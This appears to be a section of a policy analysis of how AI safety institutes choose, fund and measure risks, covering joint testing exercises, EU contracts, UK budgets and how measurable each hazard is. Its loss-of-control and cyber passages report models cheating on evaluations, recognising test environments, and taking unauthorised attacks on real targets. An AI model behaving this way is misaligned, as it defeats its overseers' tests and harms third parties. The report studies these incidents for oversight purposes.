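The only hazard tested in the first exercise was a model's tendency to make up answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that two of the three benchmarks were probably "saturated", meaning that leading models scored too well for the results to be informative. The members wanted to learn how to run a test together, and found this difficult even with school maths. Singapore first measured the model's accuracy at 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The results differed because each team's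 software read the answers differently and set a different limit on how long the model could write. After the teams compared code, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

Three well-equipped institutes can get results six points apart on children's arithmetic problems, so it is understandable that they began with questions that have right answers. They probably need this kind of practice before they can compare results on more dangerous topics.

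In the second exercise, the members asked two models questions about privacy, crime and other subjects in ten languages, and used another model to grade the replies. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that the automated grades looked fairly similar across languages. But speakers of those languages who checked the answers disagreed with the grader in several cases, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A government that relied on the automated grades could have believed that a model's safeguards worked equally well in every language.

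Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* why they chose fraud and leaks as the risks for the third exercise. Criminals already use AI to write phishing emails, and people increasingly use AI agents as personal assistants and in customer service, where the agents handle private information. In one kind of task, a user asks an agent to post tweets from a file, and one tweet contains a password. The safe response is to leave it out or ask the user.

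These reasons concern real harm, but the supply of existing tests limited what the members could do. Public datasets for agents were scarce, so the members adapted questions written for chatbots, for example by changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". Of the 158 tasks on fraud and leaks, 148 came from existing datasets. Kenya wrote the other ten, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation.

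Secrecy may explain the missing weapons tests better than difficulty does. The British and American institutes tested models' biological abilities together in 2024, so two close allies with classified facilities can run such tests. A larger group, including members that have never handled such material, would have to share questions that might help an attacker. The Canadian institute has since argued for publishing as much as possible about evaluations while withholding sensitive material such as CBRN and cyber datasets, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An international programme will therefore tend toward hazards whose tests are safe to share, which are not necessarily the most serious or the easiest to measure.

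### How much do small institutes copy?

Writing a good test takes specialists and months of work, so a small institute has good reason to borrow one. In the second exercise, the members used Inspect, a testing tool that the British institute built, for the cyber tasks. In the third, 32 of the tasks on fraud and leaks came from AgentHarm, a benchmark that researchers at the British institute helped to create. Counting the countries that study a hazard can therefore be misleading, because five institutes that run the same British benchmark have made only one, or perhaps two, independent choices of hazard.

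Singapore's officials deny that they follow others. IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026) contrasts the country's own mix of research, policy and industry with "importing governance models from the US or Europe". The agency is describing its own work, but the tests partly support its claim. The members used Singapore's own testing platform, Moonshot, for the tasks on fraud and leaks, and Singapore led the language work in both later exercises.

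Small institutes can also influence large ones. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network's members agreed that evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Singapore had done the most to turn this idea into a programme, though the idea wasn't Singapore's alone, since the American institute had run a multilingual benchmark in the first exercise.

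### From "safety" to "measurement"

At the same meeting, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change MLex reported under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). A year earlier, the network's *Mission statement* (2024) had described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help "minimize harm". On the eve of the network's launch, the members had announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes.

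In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the network's mission was to make trust "the foundation of progress". The British institute became the network's coordinator, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, promised to help partners develop "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". NIST put American aims more bluntly, announcing in February 2026 that CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for high standards of measurement.

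The name changed more than the work. Seah and colleagues had already written that the third exercise was meant mainly to improve methods, not to produce test results. In San Diego, the members also left some large questions open, including what evaluators with limited money and staff should test first, and whether each test should rest on an explicit account of how the thing measured could lead to harm. An institute that lacks such an account can measure something precisely without knowing whether it matters.

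In answer to the question about limited resources, the French institute later proposed that evaluators should first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then begin with light tests and go deeper if they find something. Asking about the decision first is a good way to avoid pointless measurement. Beginning with light tests favours hazards for which such tests exist, since a slow harm such as growing dependence on chatbots might not show up in an afternoon of testing.

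In July 2026 the members published their first guide to good practice, for outside evaluators working with companies and governments. It draws mainly on NIST's guidance on running benchmarks and covers tests that software can grade. It excludes safeguard testing, expert assessment, propensity tests and uplift studies, though the members may cover them later. Propensity tests matter most for loss of control, and uplift studies for weapons, so the guide offers evaluators little help with the central questions about either risk.

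*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automating judgement can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". Evaluators may then measure a convenient stand-in instead of what they care about. The guide advises them to treat automated grading as a deliberate choice and to check a sample of the grades against human judgement. This is unusually direct support for the measurability claim, because the network's member institutes describe the pull themselves, and it does not depend on a list of named risks.

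### What researchers would prioritise

In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. They came from AI companies, universities, campaign groups and governments, and spoke for themselves, not their employers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which resulted from the meeting, has contributors from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's IT ministry. India has never joined the network, so this is one of the few places where its officials appear alongside the others.

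They set out priorities in seven policy areas:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and sexual images made without consent
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- models that anyone can download
- loss of control

The list has no official force and no agreed ranking of the research, but it overlaps heavily with the official lists. It includes weapons, hacking and loss of control, which suggests that institutes would study them even if no government had named them. Its main additions to the EU's four compulsory risks are harms to children and to mental health.

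Bengio and colleagues describe the science of child safety as comparatively mature, and think the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't remove. The need is urgent. They cite an estimate that realistic AI videos of child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. But even a badly neglected hazard may not need many more tests, so an institute that spends little on this one may have good reason to leave the work to regulators.

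Bengio and colleagues write that research greatly under-emphasises wider effects on society because they are systemic and hard to foresee. They made "societal resilience" one of four main branches of research, though it had no section of its own in the 2025 edition. It covers tracking how people use AI, responding to incidents and preparing institutions for disruption. As an example of how to study something that looks unmeasurable, they cite researchers who analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found a sharp rise in talk of attachment and emotional dependence nearly six months before the mainstream press reported it. The method needs no access to the model, so a small institute could use it.

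The Consensus is not an independent check on the official lists, however. It drew on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and Stephen Casper, one of the Consensus's lead writers, had already argued that governments neglect harms that are hard to study. A different group might have put more weight on jobs or the concentration of power. Discrimination isn't one of the seven areas either, although IMDA, which helped organise the meeting, had recruited hundreds of people to look for it in 2024. The researchers were free to name any hazard, so official lists can't be the only reason discrimination gets less attention than it did.

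## Where does the money go?

The European Commission hires outside experts to help test AI models, and it buys their help separately for each risk. Its contracts are therefore the most direct evidence of whether an official list of risks determines how money is spent. The British, American and Canadian governments have mostly given their institutes a single sum, so outsiders can learn little about priorities from that funding.

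### The EU's contracts

In spring 2025, between the third draft and the final version of the Code of Practice, the Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, it split €9,080,000 of work into six contracts. Five each cover a kind of risk, and the sixth pays for software for testing AI agents. SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the planned value of each contract, and the six values add up to the newsletter's total. SamuelK works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts.

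| Lot | Planned value | Share of the €8m for particular risks | One of the Code's four specified risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | €1.8m | 22.5% | Yes |
| Cyber offence | €2m | 25% | Yes |
| Loss of control | €1.8m | 22.5% | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2m | 15% | Yes |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2m | 15% | No |
| Software for testing agents | €1.08m | Not tied to one risk | Not a risk |

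Each of the four specified risks got its own lot, and together these lots account for €6.8m of the €8m, or 85%. One would expect this if the list had shaped the budget. But the AI Office organised the drafting of the Code and also has to enforce the Act, so the same officials may have chosen these risks for both purposes.

The fifth lot doesn't come from the compulsory list. SamuelK describes it as covering broad social risks, such as bias, discrimination, and threats to health or free speech. The drafters had taken discrimination off the compulsory list that March, yet the Commission set aside €1.2m for this lot, the same amount as for harmful manipulation, which had stayed on the list. A risk could therefore get funding without being on the list, but this lot's money had to cover several risks. If the contractors divided it equally among those four subjects, each would get €300,000, a quarter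 of the amount for manipulation.

The lot values don't follow how easy each risk is to measure either. Loss of control got exactly as much as CBRN, although it is much harder to test. Bias, which is easy to test, shares one of the smaller lots. Hard-to-measure risks may need more money to be understood equally well, in which case equal sums still favour the measurable ones. But the differences are small enough that officials may just have split the money roughly evenly and added a little for cyber.

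The European Commission's official notice for the tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which has the same title as the law, describes similar work for all five risks. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, which describes how the harm could come about and includes scenarios and thresholds. They then build new tests that only the Commission will hold, fit existing public tests into the risk model, and write a standard procedure for reporting results. They also run red-teaming exercises and uplift studies on request.

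This order of work partly counters the streetlight effect, because the contractors have to ask how harm would happen before they choose a test. Keeping the new tests private also helps with Goodhart's law.

The sums are small for the amount of work. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI will lead the CBRN contract for three years, with two partners and three subcontractors. The contract's planned value works out to €600,000 a year. Split equally among the six organisations, that would be €100,000 each per year, perhaps enough to employ one researcher.

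The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical contract, which runs to the end of 2028. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code and is now working on tests for hazards outside the Code's compulsory list.

Contractors also carry methods from one government to another. FAR.AI's partner SecureBio (2026) calls the European work its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from CAISI in the United States. If two governments buy tests from the same supplier, their tests may become similar even if their official risk lists differ.

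Another EU body, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), offers larger sums for AI and cybersecurity. Its *Deploying Strategic Cyber Capabilities Across Europe* (2025) offered €15m for AI-based tools that detect and respond to attacks. The ECCC also budgeted €21.2m for research on protecting AI models themselves, for instance against people who plant bad examples in their training data. Together, the two grant calls are worth 18 times as much as the cyber lot, but they fund defence, while the lot funds work to find out how much AI could help an attacker.

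### Britain's October 2026 Budget

The same gap between defence and testing appears in British spending, on a much larger scale. The main source is HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget of 28 October and after months of security incidents involving AI models. In it, the government promised:

- £165m for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative
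- £120m more for AISI
- £70m for a centre that will use AI to find security weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60m for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's cyber defences

The four items total £415m, of which biosecurity gets 40%, cyber defence 31% and AISI 29%. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, lists the same four items under AI security and gives a total of "£415m+". Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*, puts AI cyber defence funding at £130m, which matches the combined funding for the shield and the centre.

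Besides these four items, Professional Security (2026), a trade publication, reports £40m in the Budget for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. It also reports £154m to strengthen cyber defences but doesn't make clear whether that includes the shield and the centre. If it does, £24m of the £154m is for something else, and if it doesn't, cyber defence gets £284m in total. The next table shows how much the shares depend on the answer.

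| What is counted | Total | Biosecurity | Cyber defence | AISI | Agentic unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four items | £415m | 40% | 31% | 29% | Not counted |
| The four items and the unit | £455m | 36% | 29% | 26% | 9% |
| The same, if the £154m includes the shield and the centre | £479m | 34% | 32% | 25% | 8% |
| The same, if the £154m is extra | £609m | 27% | 47% | 20% | 7% |

Biosecurity is the largest item unless the £154m is extra, in which case cyber defence is the largest by a wide margin. AISI's share is between a fifth and just under a third, however the money is counted.

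Most of this money won't pay for testing AI models. Of the biosecurity money, £100m will set up a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats. The other £65m will improve disease surveillance and develop treatments and other medical countermeasures for the most worrying pathogens. These countermeasures would also be useful in a natural outbreak, and a government can buy them without knowing whether chatbots make it easier to build a bioweapon. The size of the biosecurity budget is therefore poor evidence that ministers favour risks they can measure.

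Government spending on AI risks may favour those for which ministers can buy a defence. A minister can pay for a laboratory, a vaccine or a tool that finds flaws in hospital software. Nobody sells an equivalent defence against people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Most responses to that problem are rules for companies, which cost the Treasury little, so the problem could be a high priority for ministers and still barely appear in a Budget.

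The agentic unit is the clearest example of British spending on loss of control outside AISI. Its job is to deal with incidents after they happen, so it won't need a reliable way to predict whether a model will misbehave. It might still help with measurement, since evaluators could compare their tests with a record of real incidents.

The UK government has also committed money to studying AI's economic effects, a subject far from weapons and hacking. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the government announced in March that it was setting up an AI Economics Institute to work with the Future of Work Unit. In October it promised the institute another £23m over three years to study how AI is affecting productivity, growth, jobs and living standards. In its announcement *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, the government said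 it planned to open the institute to cooperation with other G7 countries.

The institute's £23m is about an eighteenth of the £415m for security, and only part of the £23m will go to studying harm, because the institute is also supposed to find out how AI could make the country richer. Still, AI's effect on jobs got its own institute even though it isn't a named risk in the EU's Code, Kyle's letter or the American institute's remit, and is hard to predict from tests on a model. Many voters worry about losing their jobs, which may matter more to a chancellor than whether a risk is on an official list or how well it can be tested.

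### AISI's own budget

The government gave AISI £240m in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). That October, the science department (DSIT, 2025) published the yearly amounts of £66m in 2025/26 and then £60m a year until 2029/30. It said the money was meant "to maintain current operations". Yearly funding fell by 9% in cash terms after the first year, and by more after inflation, at a time when AI models were improving quickly.

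The £120m announced in 2026 more than reverses that cut, but HM Treasury didn't say how many years it would cover. It would raise AISI's budget by half, to £90m a year, if spread evenly over the four years from 2026/27, or triple the budget for one year if spent all at once. HM Treasury also didn't break the money down by risk. It said the money would pay for testing new AI systems, research and the development of technical standards, all of which could apply to any hazard.

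DSIT's plans show AISI's budget as a single line, with no breakdown by risk. Counting AISI's blog posts by subject gives a rough guide to its agenda but not to its spending, because a very large persuasion study and a short post about one new model each count as one post. Cyberattacks' share of the budget could be twice their share of the posts, or half.

AISI's grants and contracts give a little more detail. The institute says it has more than £15m for grants to outside researchers, and it runs three main programmes. In May 2024 the government announced £8.5m for Systemic Safety Grants, which fund research on how to keep society safe as AI spreads. AISI had invited proposals on public opinion and social bias for these grants. The £5m Challenge Fund, announced in March 2025, covers safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15m,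 some of it from other funders, and supports alignment research, which falls under the loss of control category.

None of the three programmes focuses on weapons or hacking. The largest is about loss of control, one of the hardest named risks to measure, and the second largest is about effects on society. A programme's subject is only a rough guide to its individual projects, and some of the Challenge Fund's work on safeguards will concern weapons. But AISI's outside grants don't follow the pattern of the 2026 Budget. One likely reason is that weapons tests are secret, so they are harder to hand to universities.

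Contracts lean the other way, although too few are public to establish a pattern. In 2024 DSIT advertised a contract worth an estimated £950,000 to help AISI develop and run tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology. The contract limited any biological research to peaceful applications, so the tests would measure skills that have peaceful uses but could also help someone build a weapon.

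Two later contracts cover AI risk in general. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, received £720,000 to supply the experts who write the International AI Safety Report, according to the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025). The report's secretariat is at AISI (notice for DSIT's *International Resource*, 2025). In October 2025 DSIT paid SaferAI £63,542.92 to review AISI's methods of assessing risk. SaferAI, one of FAR.AI's partners on the EU's CBRN contract, was the only bidder.

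### The United States and Canada

In 2024 the US Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10m on setting up its AI safety institute. The UK's AISI had a budget of £66m for 2025/26, more than six times as much. In its 2024 budget, the Canadian government promised its institute C$50m over five years. These sums were for each institute as a whole.

An institute with a small budget depends heavily on work that others pay for. American developers supply their models, and CAISI's partners in defence, energy and intelligence have their own budgets. The $10m is therefore a poor measure of what the US government spends on the risks in the remit. Much of the rest is probably in defence and intelligence budgets, where AI tests would be hard to separate from other work and may be secret.

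In November 2024, the international network announced more than $11m for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes. That was more than Congress had set aside for the American institute that year. Yet deepfakes are not a separate category among the EU's four specified risks, and the American institute's 2025 remit does not mention them.

### Spending by type of risk

The table below collects these figures. The amounts cover different periods and some are plans, so adding them would be misleading. A dash means only that this comparison has no amount for that entry.

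| Risk | Institute budgets | Grants | Contracts | Defences and new bodies | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | — | — | EU €1.8m (2025); UK £950,000 (2024) | UK £165m (2026) | SamuelK; DSIT; HM Treasury |
| Cyberattack | — | EU €15m (2025) and €21.2m (2026), for defence | EU €2m (2025) | UK £130m or more (2026) | ECCC; SamuelK; HM Treasury |
| Loss of control | — | UK £15m, partly from other funders (2025) | EU €1.8m (2025) | UK £40m (2026) | Alignment Project; SamuelK; Professional Security |
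| Harmful manipulation | — | — | EU €1.2m (2025) | — | SamuelK |
| Effects on society, including bias and jobs | — | UK £8.5m (2024) | EU €1.2m (2025) | UK £23m over three years (2026) | Systemic Safety Grants; SamuelK; HM Treasury |
| Several risks, or no split | UK £66m (2025/26), then £60m a year, plus £120m (2026); US up to $10m (2024); Canada C$50m over five years (2024) | UK £5m (2025) | EU €1.08m (2025); UK £720,000 and £63,543 (2025) | — | DSIT; HM Treasury; Congress; Canada's budget; Challenge Fund; SamuelK; Find a Tender |

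Harmful manipulation has the least money earmarked for it, although it is one of the EU's four specified risks and AISI has studied it from the start. Because it is hard to measure, the low figure could be a sign of the streetlight effect. But AISI paid for its large persuasion study from a general budget, so the study doesn't appear in the manipulation row. The table covers only money that governments put under a named heading, so it can't show how little they spent on everything else.

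Weapons and cyberattack have by far the largest totals because of the last column, which is mostly defence money. The five kinds of risk are much closer together in the contracts column, which mainly covers tests and advice. The identifiable contracts for tests for weapons and hacking risks come to a few million pounds, so the totals greatly overstate what governments are known to spend on such testing.

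### Costs that the budgets hide

Governments spend heavily on staff but rarely break that spending down by risk. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, the Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that over 40 of them worked in its safety unit, and that most of these had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If each cost €100,000 a year, the unit's payroll would be about €4m, compared with roughly €3m a year for all six outside contracts. The unit's staff, many of whom know cybersecurity best, may therefore influence the Office's priorities more than the contracts do.

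Computing is even harder to account for. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5bn of publicly funded computing, 25 times its yearly budget before the increase. It shares those machines with other researchers, but if it used only 2% of their capacity over their lifetime, that would be worth £30m, or half that yearly budget.

To test whether an agent can break into a network, evaluators may run it through the same task hundreds of times, which takes a lot of computing and few people. A study of emotional dependence needs much less computing, but it has to recruit participants and pay them for weeks. If the institute gets its computing for free but has to pay participants, its accounts will understate the cost of the cyber work and could make research on people look like a larger part of the programme than it is.

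AI companies contribute too. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200m in credits for using their models, twice the public money for the laboratory. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. No comparable gift accompanied the money for the AI Economics Institute, and the credits could give biosecurity an advantage over subjects that interest the companies less. They also make a government laboratory partly dependent on two developers whose models AISI tests.

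Research on social harms is often funded from outside AI institutes' budgets, so a comparison based only on the institutes would miss it. When Kyle took bias off AISI's agenda, he referred MPs to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge. In September 2025 the EU's agency for fundamental rights invited bids for background research to support guidance on protecting those rights when organisations use AI (FRA, 2025).

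It is also hard to say how much is spent on the named AI risks, because health and defence ministries pay for protection against disease and attack whether or not AI is involved. In April 2026 the British government announced £90m to improve the cyber defences of small and medium-sized businesses. The Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government* presented the money alongside the response to AI-enabled attacks, though better passwords and software updates also protect against attackers who don't use AI. Whether to count the £90m as AI spending is a matter of judgement, and the sum is nearly four times the new money for the AI Economics Institute.

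If AISI published each research team's staff numbers, use of computing and spending on outside research every year, outsiders could see how the £120m had changed its priorities. That would help more than another Budget announcement. AISI has organised much of its research into teams named after kinds of risk, so it presumably knows how many people work on each. It could leave out the details of the sensitive tests.

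## Are the named risks the easiest to measure?

A risk is easier to measure when its test has a clear task, answers somebody can check, a human baseline (how well people do at the same task) and a link between the score and the harm. Tests of AI models rarely have all four. If official lists favour risks that are easy to measure, the named risks should do better on these four points than bias or lost jobs, which most of the lists leave out.

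### Cyberattack

Hacking comes closest to the spelling test, because the model either gets into the computer or it doesn't. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of each hacking task by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the longest tasks a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

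These figures are less solid than they look, even though this is the best-measured category. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the model's limit. AISI also caps the amount of text a model may process on each task, because without the cap the success rates are too high to calculate a task length.

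AISI's attack ranges, which are simulated company networks, are more realistic. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of one range, "The Last Ones". A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. But the networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the model started with access to them. AISI says the results don't show how models would do against defended systems in the real world, and it plans to add active defences.

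Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* relays a sceptical argument about the link between benchmark scores and harm. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair reason not to predict disaster from a score, but attackers could also have been slow or defenders quick in those few months. The website shutdowns over PHP in October 2026 show that the link exists, though nobody can calculate expected damage from a score.

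Even when a test has a checkable answer, its results need careful interpretation. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the right answer by a route the evaluators never intended receives credit without necessarily having the skill, and someone has to read the record of what it did to see how it reached the answer.

### Biological and chemical weapons

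Biology question sets have right answers and a human baseline. On AISI's questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the leading models have far surpassed them in biology. AISI says knowledge alone falls far short of the help a PhD researcher can give in a laboratory, so it also tests whether models can write procedures and work out why an experiment failed.

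Testing whether a novice could use any of this requires a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

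Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show much about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The AI group tended to do better on the partial results. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the trial because there were so few successes for the planned one.

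Whether that range is reassuring depends on how large an effect would be alarming. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. They suggest designing trials to detect the smallest ratio that would matter for safety, and give five as an example. By that standard, the trial is fairly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, since the range's upper limit is well below five, but if a doubling would be alarming, the result is inconclusive.

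The participants' experience helps explain the gap between exams and laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when a model is wrong, and that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

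Newer models may well have narrowed this gap, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. But the trial shows that a model can outscore experts on questions without giving a beginner a comparable advantage in laboratory work. The link between those scores and an actual attack is weaker still, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

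### Harmful manipulation

The best human baseline for any named risk comes from research on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a team mainly from AISI and Oxford, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

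The AI models beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics themselves, done about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser.

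Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. When it had to write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The AI's effect on opinions in the first measurement was therefore nearly seven times the lasting change.

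Persuasion is quite easy to measure, though expensive. Manipulation is harder. Political questions have no right answer, so the researchers could only measure how far people's views shifted, and a good argument can shift them just as a lie can. The EU's category is about distorting beliefs, and most people wouldn't call a fundraising conversation for a children's charity a harm. The finding most relevant to manipulation is that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones and were about equally persuaded by both.

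Researchers also disagree about personal targeting, which is part of the EU's definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and contrasts it with earlier work led by Hackenburg that found only small effects from personalisation.

### Loss of control

The tests of capabilities relevant to this risk are reasonably good. In 2025 AISI released RepliBench, which tests whether models can copy themselves. In March 2026 the institute released a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of the closed environments evaluators run them in. Both have clear tasks with checkable results.

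However, weak elicitation can make a model seem much less capable than it is. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart gave the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in its first published test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt. A missed ability matters for misuse only if an attacker finds it, but a model acting on its own might use abilities that no human had found.

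Barnett and Thiergart thought that researchers lacked even a theory of how to measure propensity. Evaluators can use a honeypot, which gives a model a chance to misbehave apparently unseen. Misbehaviour is informative, but a model that behaves well may simply have recognised the test. That possibility became less hypothetical in April 2026, when AISI described putting an open-source agent in a closed test environment, where the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

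Barnett and Thiergart had no record of serious misbehaviour by models outside the test environment, but there were several cases in 2026. OpenAI models carried out the attack on Hugging Face and hacked the Australian website. That summer AISI disclosed an incident of its own, in which agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on.

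Because the targets were real, this is better evidence than a questionnaire or a honeypot. But incidents are a poor basis for estimating how often a model misbehaves, because outsiders rarely know how many similar runs ended without trouble. Outsiders also hear only about cases that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, so a model that hid its actions well would never appear in the record.

Simulations can supply the missing rate. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Evaluators can repeat a simulation hundreds of times and compare models, though the doubt about models recognising tests remains. The two methods together give a better picture than either alone. AISI's incident came out of a cyber test, so work on cyber risk, the easiest to measure, has produced some of the best evidence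 on the hardest.

### Bias and jobs

Bias is at least as easy to test as hacking. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) counts 58,492 questions in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A typical question describes an old person and a young person and asks which is forgetful, without giving the information needed to answer. The correct response is that nobody can tell, and a model that keeps choosing the old person has shown a stereotype. A human baseline isn't essential, because the standard is equal treatment rather than human performance.

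Prandi and colleagues note that BBQ covers only nine protected characteristics, mostly as Western researchers understand them, and provides little information about combinations such as race and gender together. Its score is also only loosely linked to unfair hiring decisions. Yu and colleagues point out more generally that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. Still, biased systems have documented victims, unlike AI-assisted bioweapons.

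Jobs are the opposite case to bioweapons. Employers' payroll records show fairly directly how many people have work, in which occupations and at what pay, but it is hard to show that AI caused a change. Suppose a call centre cuts 200 of its 1,000 staff in the year it installs a chatbot, and demand for its services falls in the same year. The payroll records can't show how many of the 200 jobs were lost because of the chatbot. Comparing call centres with and without chatbots would help, but only after people had lost their jobs. An institute set up to test models before release can't get this evidence in time, which may explain better than any lack of data why it leaves the effects on jobs to others.

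The next table roughly rates each hazard on the four points. It splits loss of control in two because the ratings for the two parts differ so much.

| Hazard | Clear task? | Checkable answer? | Human baseline? | Link to real harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes, if evaluators watch for cheating | Yes, partly estimated | Moderate; test networks are undefended |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak for questions, better for laboratory trials |
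| Manipulation | Yes, for persuasion | Only a change of opinion | Very good | Weak |
| Loss of control: capability | Yes | Yes, but failure proves little | Not much use | Moderate |
| Loss of control: propensity | Hard to define | Only when the model misbehaves | No | Strong for incidents, uncertain for tests |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | Not essential | Moderate; the harm itself is well documented |
| Jobs | No test of the model alone | Payroll counts | Employment before AI | Direct measure of harm, unclear cause |

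Ease of measurement doesn't explain the choice of named risks very well. Bias is about as easy to measure as cyberattack, but the EU made it optional and AISI dropped it. A model's tendency to escape control is the hardest to measure, yet nearly every official list includes loss of control. Cyberattack is the only named risk that is clearly easy to measure.

### What the public benchmarks cover

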